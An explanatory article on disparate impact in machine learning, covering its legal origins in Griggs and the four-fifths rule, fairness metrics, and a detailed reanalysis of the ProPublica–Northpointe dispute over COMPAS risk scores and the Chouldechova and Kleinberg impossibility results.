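# Disparate impact in machine learning: what the cases of criminal-risk scores, Facebook ads and social-media feeds showed

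## What disparate impact means and how it is measured

Disparate impact is a worse outcome for a protected group, such as Black people or women, from a rule or system that appears neutral, whether or not anyone intended it. The term comes from American employment law, which distinguishes it from disparate treatment, where people are treated differently because of a protected trait such as race or sex. Refusing to interview women is disparate treatment. An employer who requires every applicant to take the same strength test treats them alike, but the test will probably turn away more women than men, and that difference is a disparate impact.

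With machine learning, the idea spread well beyond hiring. A machine-learning model is a program that uses patterns in past records to predict something about new people, for example whether a defendant will reoffend or whether a user will click on an ad. Usually nobody has written a rule about race into it. Barocas and Selbst (2016) brought the legal concept to this field in *Big Data's Disparate Impact*, where they worked out how employment law would apply to decisions based on such models. They argued that the discrimination is almost always an unintended result of using the model rather than a programmer's choice, so its source can be unusually hard to find or to explain to a court. In the same year, the news organisation ProPublica published its analysis of COMPAS, a score that American courts use to estimate a defendant's risk of reoffending. The analysis set off a long dispute over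 whether the score was biased against Black defendants. Researchers later asked similar questions about Facebook's ads and about the ranking and removal of posts on social media.

### Griggs and the three-step test

The legal doctrine goes back to the Supreme Court's *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971). Duke Power ran a generating station at Draper, North Carolina, with 95 employees, 14 of them Black. The company openly kept its Black workers in the Labor Department, where the best-paid jobs paid less than the worst-paid jobs in the other four departments. When Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the federal ban on employment discrimination, took effect in July 1965, the company dropped that policy and began to require a high school diploma from anyone who wanted to move out of Labor. New recruits to the better departments also had to pass two aptitude tests. A few months later, the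 company let existing employees without a diploma transfer if they passed two general tests, but about half of all high school graduates would have failed to reach the required scores.

These requirements applied to everyone but affected Black and white people unequally. In the 1960 census, 34% of white men in North Carolina had finished high school, compared with 12% of Black men. In another case, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, had found that 58% of white candidates and 6% of Black candidates passed a set of tests that included the two Duke Power used for transfers.

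The appeals court found no intention to discriminate and upheld the requirements. The Supreme Court reversed that ruling without a dissent. It accepted that the company might have meant well (Duke Power paid two-thirds of the tuition for employees who went back to finish high school), but held that Congress had aimed the law at "the consequences of employment practices, not simply the motivation". The company lost because it had not shown that either requirement was related to the work, a question it had never seriously studied. A vice president testified only that the requirements would generally improve the workforce. White employees hired before the diploma rule were doing the same jobs satisfactorily, and winning promotion, without a diploma. The Court added that Title VII does not oblige an employer to hire anyone because he belongs to a minority, and that employers may go on using tests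 that reasonably measure performance in the job.

In 1991 Congress amended Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 to include the disparate impact doctrine, and a case now has three steps. The complainant must first show that a particular practice causes a disparity by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. The employer must then show that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity. If the employer does so, the complainant can still win by identifying a less discriminatory alternative that the employer refuses to adopt, such as another test that predicts performance about as well. Federal agencies have retreated from enforcing this part of the law since 2025, but the statute remains in force and private plaintiffs may still sue under it, as Zheliabovskii (2026) noted in *DOJ Opinion Calls Disparate Impact Theory Unconstitutional*.

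A disparity by itself is therefore not unlawful. Researchers who examine a system from outside can often measure the disparity, but they rarely know enough about the owner's reasons and options to predict the outcome of the other two steps. Title VII applies only to employers, employment agencies and unions, not to a judge who consults a risk score or a company that decides the order of posts. Researchers who speak of disparate impact in those settings are using the concept without alleging a breach of the statute.

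### The four-fifths rule

Guidelines that the EEOC adopted in 1978 include a quick check for whether a disparity is large enough to count, called the four-fifths rule. Under this rule, one group's selection rate is substantially lower than another's if it is less than 80% of the other group's rate. The EEOC's *Select Issues*, a guidance document on hiring software, gives an example in which 80 white and 40 Black applicants take a personality test scored by an algorithm, and 48 of the white and 12 of the Black applicants advance. The selection rates are 60% for white applicants and 30% for Black applicants. The second rate is 50% of the first, so the difference is substantial under the rule.

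The four-fifths rule is a rule of thumb, not the legal test, as the EEOC points out. The ratio ignores the number of people involved. If an employer hires three of five men and two of five women, the ratio is 67%, but the gap could easily be due to chance. If a large employer hires 50% of 10,000 men and 45% of 10,000 women, the ratio is 90%, well above the 80% threshold, but chance would almost never produce that gap. For this reason, courts tend to give more weight to tests of statistical significance.

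Computer scientists nonetheless took the rule for the law. Watkins, McKenna and Chen (2022), in *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact*, traced how it became a formula that researchers call "disparate impact" and build into popular fairness software:

$$\frac{\Pr(C=\text{yes}\mid X=0)}{\Pr(C=\text{yes}\mid X=1)}\le 0.8$$

Here *C* is the decision, *X* = 1 marks the majority group and *X* = 0 everyone else. The original rule compares each group with whichever group has the highest selection rate, which need not be the majority. The formula also gives a different answer if one counts rejections instead of acceptances. Suppose 98% of one group and 94% of another pass a screening. The ratio of pass rates is 96%, which looks harmless, but the second group fails three times as often as the first. The formula also leaves out the employer's justification and the search for an alternative.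 Watkins and colleagues concluded that a ratio below 0.8 is neither necessary nor sufficient for a court to find disparate impact. *Bridging Research Gaps Between Academic Research and Legal Investigations of Algorithmic Discrimination* (2025) also criticizes the rule's prominence in machine learning, but it wrongly says the Supreme Court endorsed the rule in Griggs. That opinion never mentions the rule and came out seven years before the guidelines.

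### Scores, thresholds and errors

Selection rates measure how often a system gives members of each group a favourable result. Most of the argument over risk scores has been about how often the scores are wrong for each group, which selection rates do not measure.

A risk model typically gives each person a score, say from 1 to 10. To turn the score into a decision somebody has to choose a threshold, so that 7 and above, for instance, counts as high risk. Lowering the threshold catches more of the people who will reoffend and also flags more of the people who will not. Raising it spares more of the harmless and misses more of the others. The data cannot settle where the line should go, because the answer depends on how bad one thinks each mistake is. (Separate thresholds for separate groups might look like an easy way to even out the results. In employment Title VII forbids them: an employer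 may not use different cut-off scores by race or sex.)

The table below describes 200 invented people, 100 in each of two groups, after someone has set a threshold and waited two years to see who reoffended.

| | Reoffended | Did not reoffend | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A, high risk | 42 | 18 | 60 |
| Group A, low risk | 8 | 32 | 40 |
| Group B, high risk | 28 | 12 | 40 |
| Group B, low risk | 12 | 48 | 60 |

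Four measures come straight out of these counts.

| Measure | Definition | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | Share of the whole group that reoffended | 50/100 = 50% | 40/100 = 40% |
| False positive rate | Among people who did not reoffend, the share with a high-risk rating | 18/50 = 36% | 12/60 = 20% |
| False negative rate | Among people who reoffended, the share with a low-risk rating | 8/50 = 16% | 12/40 = 30% |
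| Positive predictive value | Among people with a high-risk rating, the share who reoffended | 42/60 = 70% | 28/40 = 70% |

A fifth measure, calibration, requires that people with the same score reoffend at the same rate in every group. This score meets this requirement because, in both groups, 70% of the people rated high risk reoffended, as did 20% of those rated low risk (8 of 40 and 12 of 60).

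Whether the score is fair to Group A depends on the measure. It is fair by positive predictive value, since 30% of high-risk ratings are wrong in each group. It is unfair by the false positive rate, since 36% of the people in Group A who did not reoffend were rated high-risk, compared with 20% in Group B. Both measures use the same wrong ratings, 18 in Group A and 12 in Group B, but the first divides by everyone rated high-risk and the second by everyone who did not reoffend. A judge may care most about how often high-risk ratings turn out right, while a defendant who does not intend to reoffend has more reason to care about the false positive rate.

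A score has predictive parity if its positive predictive value is the same across groups, and error-rate balance if its false positive and false negative rates are the same. The invented score has predictive parity but not error-rate balance, because the two groups have different base rates, meaning that different shares of them reoffend. If 70% of the high-risk people and 20% of the low-risk people reoffend in both groups, the group that reoffends more overall must have a larger share of its people in the high-risk category, including a larger share of those who do not reoffend. If the base rates were equal, the two halves of the table would be identical.

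### Proxies and biased labels

Keeping race out of a model seldom prevents disparate impact, because other variables, called proxies, carry the same information. For example, if one postcode has 800 Black and 200 white residents and another has 200 Black and 800 white residents, a model that flags everyone in the first postcode flags 80% of the Black residents and 20% of the white ones, even if it has no data on race. The diploma requirement in Griggs worked in much the same way, because Black North Carolinians had gone to inferior segregated schools.

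Deleting every proxy is not a simple fix either, because accurate predictions often depend on factors that correlate with a protected trait. There is no obvious point at which the correlation becomes worrying, or at which a factor is useful enough to keep anyway. Barocas (2019) discussed this problem as "redundant encodings" in *How Machines Learn to Discriminate*. The legal scholar Ignacio Cofone called blocking protected attributes ineffective and proposed altering the training data instead. Leaving race out also does not rule out disparate treatment. The legal concept depends on intent, although fairness researchers often equate it with the use of race as an input. An employer who selects by postcode in order to keep Black applicants out is discriminating intentionally, even if the model never uses race.

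Another problem comes from the label, which is the outcome the model learns to predict. Recidivism means reoffending, but courts and researchers nearly always measure it as a new arrest or charge. Suppose 300 people in each of two groups of 1,000 commit an offence, and the police arrest half of the offenders in one group and a quarter in the other. The records will contain 150 arrests for the first group and 75 for the second. A model that learns from them will rate the first group as twice as dangerous, though both groups offended at the same rate. Anyone who checks the model against the same arrest records will find it accurate and well calibrated. A hiring model trained on managers' past choices has the same problem and can, as Barocas and Selbst put it, "inherit the prejudices of prior decision makers".

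An unbalanced sample can make a model less accurate for some groups even when the labels are sound. If 950 of 1,000 training records come from one group, the model will mostly fit that group's patterns, and it can do badly on the other 50 people with little effect on its average accuracy.

### Three kinds of evidence

In an audit, outsiders or a system's owner test its outputs to see whether it treats groups differently. The audits of risk scores, ads and feeds use three kinds of evidence, each prone to different errors.

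Researchers who use official records collect the scores that defendants received, match them to later arrests, and compute the measures in the tables above. The people and the consequences are real, and if the researchers publish the data, anyone who disagrees can redo the analysis. But the records contain only what officials wrote down, so they omit undetected offences and anything that jailed defendants might have done if released.

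In outside tests, researchers use content they make themselves. They might buy two ads with the same budget and the same eligible audience, change only the picture, and compare the people each ad reaches. Because the researchers control what differs, they can tie a gap in the results to its cause far more firmly than they could from records. They cannot easily tell how often the same thing happens with ordinary ads, or which part of the platform's software is responsible. They may also have to estimate the race of the people reached, since a platform need not report it.

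Internal company studies have the best data, because a platform's own staff can see every post and view and can run experiments on millions of users. But those staff work for the company they are studying, which decides what they examine, whether to publish the findings and how much detail to release. Outsiders usually cannot check the numbers.

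## COMPAS in Broward County: what ProPublica measured

COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions) is a set of risk scores that the company Northpointe developed in 1998 and sold to courts, jails and probation departments across the United States. In May 2016 four ProPublica reporters compared the scores of people arrested in Broward County, Florida, with their later arrests. The article *Machine Bias* (Angwin, Larson and colleagues, 2016) presented the results, and a separate methods paper, *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, explained the statistics. The two differ in places, and some later confusion about the study comes from reading only the article.

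### The questionnaire and the scores

Northpointe's software computes the scores from 137 items. Defendants answer some of them, and the rest come from criminal records. The questionnaire asks whether a parent ever went to jail, how many of the defendant's friends take illegal drugs, and how often the defendant got into fights at school. It also asks defendants whether they agree with statements such as "A hungry person has a right to steal", but it does not ask about race.

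The company keeps the exact calculation secret, but its manual, the *Practitioners Guide to COMPAS* (2012), lists the main inputs. The general recidivism score draws on criminal history, criminal associates, drug involvement and early signs of juvenile delinquency. The violence score is a weighted sum of current age, age at first arrest, history of violence, history of noncompliance, and problems with work or education. Age has a large weight. The guide describes a 51-year-old man, first arrested at 33, whose history of violence puts him in the top tenth of offenders. He gets a 3 out of 10 for risk of violence. If he were 25 and had first been arrested at 16, he would get an 8.

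The scores are ranks from 1 to 10, not probabilities. The software compares a person's raw result with those of a "norm group" of earlier offenders, divided into ten equal parts. A score of 4 means that about 60% of the norm group looks riskier and about 30% looks less risky. Northpointe labels 1 to 4 low, 5 to 7 medium and 8 to 10 high. Each agency chooses its norm group, such as people in jail or on probation, so the same answers can produce different scores in different places. In its guide, Northpointe also warns that the scores identify high-risk groups rather than high-risk individuals, and it expects staff to disagree with the scores in about 10% of cases.

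Broward County, which includes Fort Lauderdale, adopted COMPAS in 2008. Its jails were crowded, and the sheriff's office hoped to find defendants it could safely release before trial instead of building another jail. Nearly everyone arrested in the county received a score soon after booking, except people charged with murder and other capital crimes, who could not get pretrial release anyway. The scores went to the judges who decided on release, but Broward did not use them in sentencing. In 2010, researchers at Florida State University examined the county's scores and found them equally accurate across races, but they did not check whether the software sorted Black and white defendants differently into low and high risk.

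### Matching scores to arrests

ProPublica chose Broward because it was a large county that used COMPAS before trial, and because Florida has strong open-records laws. Through a records request to the sheriff's office, ProPublica obtained the scores of all 18,610 people assessed in 2013 and 2014. The reporters discarded assessments made at parole, probation and other stages, which left 11,757 people scored before trial.

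To find out what these people did next, the reporters downloaded about 80,000 criminal records, running to 1 April 2016, from the county clerk's website and added jail and prison records. They matched records to scores by first name, last name and date of birth. Clerks sometimes entered a name or date wrongly, so some scores were matched to the wrong record. The reporters found 15 errors in a random sample of 400 cases, a rate of 3.75%. That rate is too low to produce the racial gaps they reported, which exceed 15 percentage points.

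ProPublica defined recidivism as a new arrest within two years, so it measured arrests rather than crimes. The new offence had to lead to a jail booking and come after the one that prompted the score. Misdemeanours counted, even driving with an expired licence, but traffic tickets, some municipal ordinance violations and arrests for missing a court date did not. ProPublica took the two-year limit from the guide published by Northpointe, the score's maker. Its definition was close to the outcome the scale was built to predict, which according to the guide is a new misdemeanour or felony within two years.

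Finally, ProPublica counted every score above 4 as "higher risk", which combined the medium and high bands. They did this because the *Practitioners Guide to COMPAS* states that medium and high scores "garner more interest from supervision agencies than low scores". This is rather weak support, because the guide also describes a medium score as average for the norm group. Many of the people ProPublica counted as predicted reoffenders therefore had scores that Northpointe labelled average.

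### The two tables

For its main comparison, ProPublica kept people who were arrested again within two years or who had spent at least two years outside custody. That left 7,214 people, of whom 3,696 were Black and 2,454 were white. Most of the others were Hispanic.

| Black defendants | Low (1–4) | Medium or high (5–10) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No new arrest | 990 | 805 | 1,795 |
| New arrest | 532 | 1,369 | 1,901 |

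| White defendants | Low (1–4) | Medium or high (5–10) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No new arrest | 1,139 | 349 | 1,488 |
| New arrest | 461 | 505 | 966 |

The measures defined earlier follow from these counts.

| Measure | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 1,901/3,696 = 51.4% | 966/2,454 = 39.4% |
| False positive rate | 805/1,795 = 44.8% | 349/1,488 = 23.5% |
| False negative rate | 532/1,901 = 28.0% | 461/966 = 47.7% |
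| Positive predictive value | 1,369/2,174 = 63.0% | 505/854 = 59.1% |

(The article gives the first false positive rate as 44.9%, a difference of rounding.)

Among people with no new arrest, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have a medium or high score. Among people with a new arrest, white defendants were much more likely to have a low score. Both gaps disadvantage Black defendants, but the predictive values do not, since a medium or high score was followed by a new arrest slightly more often for Black defendants than for white defendants. Low-scoring Black defendants also had a new arrest more often than low-scoring white defendants (35% against 29%). Northpointe disputed the study, and the argument that followed was largely about which of these rates measures bias.

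ProPublica released its data, and *Predicting Crime*, a chapter of the course Elements of Data Science, confirms the arithmetic by reproducing both tables with identical counts. *Demo*, part of the fairness-testing software toolkit Responsibly, applies the same threshold to the smaller sample of 6,172 people that ProPublica used for its regressions. The false positive rates in that sample are 42.3% for Black defendants and 22.0% for white defendants, so the gap appears in both samples.

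The racial gap in false positive rates remained when ProPublica counted only scores of 8 to 10 as high risk, leaving out medium scores. The rates fell to 16% for Black defendants and 5% for white defendants. The gap shrank from 21 percentage points to 11, but the rate for Black defendants went from about two times the rate for white defendants to about three times.

The reporters built the same tables for the violence score, using the FBI's definition of violent crime: murder, manslaughter, forcible rape, robbery and aggravated assault. Of 1,986 people with a medium or high score, 389 had a new arrest for a violent crime, the 20% reported in the article. The false positive rate was 38% for Black defendants and 18% for white defendants, and the false negative rate was 38% for Black defendants and 63% for white defendants. Predictive value was again slightly higher for Black defendants, at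 21% compared with 17% for white defendants.

A precision of 20% means that four in five of these warnings were wrong, which is a weak basis for keeping somebody in jail. But only 11% of everyone scored had a violent arrest, so any threshold that flags almost a third of them will mostly flag people who don't have one. The people flagged were still about two and a half times as likely to have a violent arrest as those with a low violence score, 8% of whom had one.

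### What the regressions controlled for

The tables don't show whether Black defendants had higher scores only because they had longer records or were younger. To check, ProPublica used a logistic regression, which estimates how each factor changes the odds of a yes-or-no result while the others stay fixed. Here the result was whether a person scored above 4, and the factors were race, sex, age group, number of prior offences, whether the current charge was a misdemeanour or a felony, and whether the person had a new arrest in the next two years.

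The coefficient for Black defendants was 0.477, which multiplies the odds of a higher score by $e^{0.477} = 1.61$. The article's figure of "45 percent" comes from converting that odds ratio into a ratio of probabilities. D-Lab's *Bias in the Data (Risk of Recidivism Analysis)*, a tutorial that reruns ProPublica's code, gives the formula:

$$\text{relative risk}=\frac{OR}{1-p_0+p_0\times OR}$$

*OR* is the odds ratio and *p*₀ is the probability of a higher score for a reference person. The reference person is a white man aged 25 to 45 with a felony charge, no prior offences and no new arrest. His probability is about 18%, while that of an otherwise identical Black man is 26%, which is 45% higher.

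The figure applies to that reference person, although the article's claim that Black defendants were 45% more likely to get a higher score, allowing for the other factors, reads like an average over everybody. The relative difference is smaller for people who were likely to get a higher score anyway. By the same coefficients, a man under 25 with a felony charge, two prior offences and a later arrest has a 73% probability of a higher score if he is white and 82% if he is Black, a relative difference of only 11%. The "77 percent" for the violence score comes from the same calculation on 4,020 people, where the reference probability is about 10% and rises to 17% for a Black defendant.

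The reporters controlled for whether a defendant was later arrested, although nobody could have known this when the software produced the score. They did so because more Black than white defendants had a new arrest, so Black defendants' higher scores might simply have been accurate. With this control, the regression compares Black and white defendants who had the same outcome.

This only partly answers the objection, because whether someone was arrested is a crude measure of how risky they were at the start. A man with a 60% chance of arrest has a 40% chance of avoiding it, and if he does, he is put in the same category as a man whose chance of arrest was 10%. So even among people with no new arrest, an accurate score can be higher on average for the group with the higher base rate, as the invented score in the previous section was. We would expect such a score to produce a positive coefficient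 for race. The regression is therefore closer to an adjusted version of the error-rate comparison than to separate evidence of bias.

The regression also omits much of what Northpointe fed into the score, including drug use, friends, schooling and work. Any of these that differs by race will affect the coefficient for race. Angwin and colleagues wrote that their test "isolated the effect of race", but that claim is too strong because the model has these gaps and the score does not include a question about race. Tim Brennan, Northpointe's co-founder, told them that it was hard to build a score without items that correlate with race, such as poverty and joblessness, and that removing them reduces accuracy. By his account, the gap came through proxies. It could still be a disparate impact, but the regression does not show that the software treated two otherwise identical defendants differently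 because one was Black.

### How well the scores ranked people

ProPublica also measured how well the scores rank people, which, unlike error rates, doesn't depend on a threshold. It used a Cox model, which compares how quickly people in different groups are arrested again. The analysis covered 10,314 defendants and excluded time spent in custody. Its summary figure, the concordance, is how often the person who reoffends has the higher score in a randomly chosen pair. Guessing would give 50%.

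The concordance was 63.6% with the three bands (low, medium and high) and 66.4% with the full scale from 1 to 10. For the violence score it was 65.1%. Northpointe's own 2009 study of 2,328 people found 68% and cited a rule of thumb that 70% or more is satisfactory. By either estimate, the score was informative but not very good. People in the high band were rearrested at 3.5 times the rate of people in the low band.

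The concordance was almost the same for white defendants (62.5%) and Black defendants (62.3%). This is compatible with the unequal error rates, because concordance within a group depends only on how the scores rank its members. Adding two points to every Black defendant's score would keep the ranking the same but move many more Black defendants across the threshold.

ProPublica also tested whether the bands had the same meaning for each race. High-scoring white defendants had new arrests at 3.61 times the rate of low-scoring white defendants, while the ratio for Black defendants was 2.99. ProPublica concluded that the score performed differently by race, although the difference fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.057), and the violence score showed no such difference. More importantly, according to the model's coefficients, Black defendants had new arrests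 at about 1.3 times the rate of white defendants in the low band and about 1.1 times in the high band. If Northpointe's software had been exaggerating the risk of Black defendants relative to white ones, Black defendants should have had a lower arrest rate than white defendants in the same band.

The scores overstated women's risk relative to men's. An estimated 47.5% of high-scoring women had a new arrest within two years, compared with 61.2% of high-scoring men. D-Lab's *Bias in the algorithm*, which reruns this part of the analysis, likens a woman rated high-risk to a man rated medium-risk. Northpointe offered a separate test for women, but Broward did not use it.

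### The article and the methods paper

The article's subtitle described software used across the country to predict future criminals as "biased against blacks". The methods paper supports a narrower claim about one county. Among people scored before trial there in 2013 and 2014, Black defendants without a new arrest were nearly twice as likely as white defendants without one to have medium or high scores. Courts in several other states used COMPAS for sentencing or probation, but the reporters did not test the scores there.

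The methods paper also reports predictive values of 63% and 59% and nearly equal concordance, which complicate the charge of bias. The article leaves these figures out. Its table shows only the two error rates, and the only related remark in its text is that the algorithm made mistakes with both groups "at roughly the same rate". A similar sentence in the first published version of the methods paper (Larson, Mattu and colleagues, 2016) gave 59% and 63% as the rates of mistakes. They are the rates at which higher-risk ratings proved right, and ProPublica later corrected the wording.

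The article also described accuracy loosely. A caption gave the share of correct predictions as 61%, but that is the positive predictive value for all defendants. The share of all ratings that proved correct, including low ones, was 65%. The same caption described Black people as almost twice as likely to be "labeled a higher risk but not actually re-offend". Taken literally, that describes 805 of 3,696 Black defendants (22%) and 349 of 2,454 white defendants (14%), a ratio of about one and a half. The ratio is nearly two only among people who had no new arrest.

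ProPublica's article opened with two cases. Brisha Borden, a Black 18-year-old with a juvenile record of misdemeanours, was rated high risk after she and a friend took a child's bicycle and scooter. Vernon Prater, a white 41-year-old who had served five years for armed robbery and attempted armed robbery, was rated low risk after shoplifting tools worth $86.35. Two years later Borden had no new charges, and Prater was serving eight years for another theft. The cases illustrate the two kinds of error well, but the reporters chose them, and only the tables show how common such errors were.

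Angwin and colleagues found that people with higher scores spent slightly longer in custody before trial, but acknowledged that this could have other causes, such as difficulty paying bond. They did not establish that the scores kept more Black defendants in jail. John Hurley, the judge who oversaw most of Broward's release hearings, told them he had not relied on COMPAS in a couple of years. He had raised Borden's bond from the recommended $0 to $1,000, and she spent two nights in jail, but he could not recall whether her score had influenced him.

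## Northpointe's reply, and why both sides' figures were correct

Northpointe denied that COMPAS was racially biased. Its *Response to ProPublica* introduced a 37-page reanalysis that three company researchers, William Dieterich, Christina Mendoza and Tim Brennan, finished in July 2016. Three researchers outside the company circulated a second rebuttal that summer. Both groups used the records ProPublica had released, and they disagreed with the reporters mainly about what to calculate from them.

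### Two rebuttals

Northpointe's researchers argued that the score ranked Black defendants by risk about as well as it ranked white defendants, which they called "accuracy equity". They also argued that it had predictive parity, and ProPublica's tables roughly support that claim. In those tables, 37% of Black defendants and 41% of white defendants with medium or high scores had no new arrest.

Northpointe considered this the error rate that matters to anyone using the score. A judge at a bail hearing sees the score but cannot know who will not be arrested again. ProPublica's answer quoted the company as calling the unequal false positive rates "a natural consequence of using unbiased scoring rules" for groups with different distributions of scores.

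Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp published the outside rebuttal, *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*, in the journal *Federal Probation* in September 2016. They said they were not endorsing COMPAS or the use of risk scores in sentencing. They worried that ProPublica's article would turn lawmakers against risk scores just as both parties were looking for ways to reduce the prison population. Lowenkamp worked for the office that administers the federal courts and had co-written a study that cleared the courts' own risk score of racial bias.

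The analysis covered 5,278 Black and white defendants. Ranking accuracy, on a measure close to ProPublica's concordance, was 70% for Black defendants and 69% for white defendants, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

In its regression, ProPublica had predicted the score from race, later arrest and other factors. Flores and colleagues instead predicted later arrest from the score, age and sex, and found that adding race hardly improved the prediction. At the same score, age and sex, a Black defendant's odds of a new arrest were 1.09 times a white defendant's, a difference that was not statistically significant. Researchers in educational and psychological testing usually check for bias this way, and count a test as biased if the same score predicts different results for different groups.

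The shares with a new arrest in each band were also similar.

| COMPAS band | White defendants with a new arrest | Black defendants with a new arrest |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 29% | 35% |
| Medium | 53% | 56% |
| High | 73% | 75% |

The gap in the low band probably comes partly from the band's width. White defendants' scores cluster near the bottom of the scale, so the average white defendant in the low band has a lower score than the average Black defendant there.

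### The objections to the cut-off and the sample

Both rebuttals objected that ProPublica had counted medium scores as predictions of reoffending. This is a fair criticism of the label "higher risk", but the racial gap remains when only high scores are counted. With that cut-off, Flores and colleagues found false positive rates of 14% for Black defendants and 5% for white defendants, close to ProPublica's own figures for the same cut-off. The false negative rates rose to 62% and 80%. Flores and colleagues described this as a somewhat different pattern, and the errors do shift from false positives to false negatives, but Black defendants still had the higher false positive rate and white defendants the higher false negative rate.

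Critics of ProPublica's study objected that Northpointe had developed the recidivism scales for people on probation or parole, while ProPublica studied people awaiting trial. They thought this alone discredited the study. But Broward officials gave these scores to people awaiting trial, so the reporters tested the use that affected defendants. If the scales were unsuitable for that use, the fault lay with the county and perhaps the company. The scores also worked about as well in Broward as in Northpointe's own validation study, which counts against the claim that they were wrong for this population.

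Flores and colleagues had a stronger argument when they criticised ProPublica for concluding that the bands meant different things for different races. The difference was not statistically significant, even though the sample of more than 10,000 people was large enough that trivial differences can reach significance.

### ProPublica's answer

ProPublica stood by its conclusions. Its reporters accepted that higher scores were correct about equally often for both races, but argued that this reflected the point of view of the judges who used them. They thought the important question for defendants was how likely the score was to wrongly label them future criminals. The statistician Andrew Gelman told the reporters that a score could be unbiased from the sentencer's perspective and still be biased from the defendant's.

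ProPublica then compared the share of each group rated medium or high risk with the share that had a new arrest. The software had rated 59% of Black defendants medium or high, though only 51% had a new arrest, and 35% of white defendants, though 39% had one. ProPublica read this as overprediction for one group and underprediction for the other. That reading treats a score above 4 as a prediction that the person will reoffend, but the score only puts the person in a band where around 60% do. A perfectly calibrated score can produce the same pattern. The invented score in the first section rated 60% of Group A high risk when 50% reoffended, and 40% of Group B when 40% did.

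ProPublica's *Technical Response to Northpointe* addressed the company's objections one by one. The reporters conceded that four of 10,985 records in one analysis contained overlapping dates, which did not affect the results. Northpointe had also complained that they ignored base rates. In response, they pointed to their regression, which controlled for later arrest, and to the likelihood ratio, which is the share of reoffenders with a higher score divided by the share of non-reoffenders with one. The ratio was 1.61 for Black defendants and 2.23 for white defendants, and ProPublica concluded that a white defendant with a higher score was more likely to reoffend than a Black defendant with one.

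ProPublica's own tables contradict that conclusion. A likelihood ratio is only the factor by which a higher score multiplies the odds of a new arrest. Black defendants started from odds of 1.06 (1,901 with a new arrest to 1,795 without). Multiplied by 1.61, these become 1.70, or a probability of 63%. White defendants' odds rose by a larger factor, 2.23, but from a lower starting point of 0.65, so they reached only 1.45, or 59%.

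The main reply contains a similar slip. It says that 45% of Black defendants rated higher risk were misclassified, compared with 23% of white ones. Those figures are the shares of defendants with no new arrest who had been rated higher risk. Among defendants rated higher risk, 37% of Black defendants and 41% of white defendants had no new arrest, and these are the figures Northpointe relied on.

### The identity that connects the two sets of figures

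Alexandra Chouldechova, a statistician at Carnegie Mellon University, showed that the two sides' measures are tied together by arithmetic. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, wrote the connection as an equation that holds in any group, for any score and any cut-off:

$$FPR=\frac{p}{1-p}\times\frac{1-PPV}{PPV}\times(1-FNR)$$

FPR and FNR are the false positive and false negative rates, PPV is the positive predictive value, and *p* is the base rate.

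The derivation takes only a few steps. In a group of *N* people, *pN* reoffend. The score flags a share 1 − FNR of them, so it correctly flags *pN*(1 − FNR) people. Among everyone it flags, PPV is the share flagged correctly and 1 − PPV the share flagged wrongly, so there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong flags for every correct one. Multiplying gives the number of false positives:

$$pN\,(1-FNR)\times\frac{1-PPV}{PPV}$$

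The false positive rate is this number divided by the number of people who do not reoffend, (1 − *p*)*N*. *N* cancels, which gives the equation.

If two groups have the same predictive value and the same false negative rate but different base rates, the second and third factors are equal and the first is not, so the false positive rates must differ. Predictive parity and error-rate balance therefore cannot both hold when base rates differ, except in the trivial cases where the score produces no false positives or correctly flags nobody.

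The Broward figures fit the equation exactly, as they must. The last two rows of the table below are hypothetical. In them, each group keeps its own base rate but takes the other group's predictive value and false negative rate.

| | *p*/(1 − *p*) | (1 − PPV)/PPV | 1 − FNR | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black defendants (base rate 51.4%) | 1.059 | 0.588 | 0.720 | 44.8% |
| White defendants (base rate 39.4%) | 0.649 | 0.691 | 0.523 | 23.5% |
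| White base rate, Black defendants' PPV and FNR | 0.649 | 0.588 | 0.720 | 27.5% |
| Black base rate, white defendants' PPV and FNR | 1.059 | 0.691 | 0.523 | 38.3% |

If white defendants had had the same values as Black defendants on both measures, their false positive rate would have been 27.5%, still far below the Black rate of 44.8%. The difference in base rates alone therefore produces a gap of about 17 points, compared with the actual gap of 21. Giving Black defendants the white values instead produces a gap of about 15 points. Either way, when the other two measures are equal, the unequal base rates produce most of the disparity that ProPublica found.

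Chouldechova also used the equation to calculate the effect of removing the gap while keeping predictive parity. Lowering Black defendants' false positive rate to the white rate, with their predictive value set at the white level of 59%, would raise their false negative rate from 28% to about 70%, so the score would miss most of the Black defendants who went on to have a new arrest. She thought it might sometimes be better to give up predictive parity, for example by using different cut-offs for the two groups.

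Chouldechova used her result to show that a score with predictive parity can still have a disparate impact, depending on what officials do with it. If everyone rated higher risk spent 30 more days in jail than everyone rated low, Black defendants would, on average, spend longer in jail than white defendants. The difference would be 6.4 days among people who would have had no new arrest (30 days multiplied by the gap in false positive rates) and 5.9 days among people who would have had one (30 days multiplied by the gap in false negative rates). If a high score led to help instead, such as a place on a treatment programme, the same gaps would favour Black defendants.

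She also checked whether long criminal records explained the gap, and found that they explained part of it. Among people with no new arrest, the odds of a higher score were 2.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white defendants. After she adjusted for age, sex, prior offences and the seriousness of the charge, they were 1.72 times as high.

### The theorem of Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan

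Chouldechova's equation applies to a score that someone has cut into two categories. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a related result for scores that give each person a probability. They set out three conditions:

- **Calibration within groups:** in each group, among people who get a score of, say, 30%, 30% reoffend.
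- **Balance for the negative class:** people who do not reoffend have the same average score in both groups.
- **Balance for the positive class:** people who do reoffend have the same average score in both groups.

The two balance conditions are versions of equal false positive and false negative rates that need no cut-off. Calibration here is slightly stricter than elsewhere in the COMPAS debate, because the score must equal the actual rate of reoffending as well as mean the same thing in each group. COMPAS scores are ranks, so applying this definition would first require converting each rank into the share of people at that rank who reoffend.

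The theorem is that a score can meet all three conditions only if it predicts perfectly, giving 100% to everyone who will reoffend and 0% to everyone else, or if the two groups have the same base rate.

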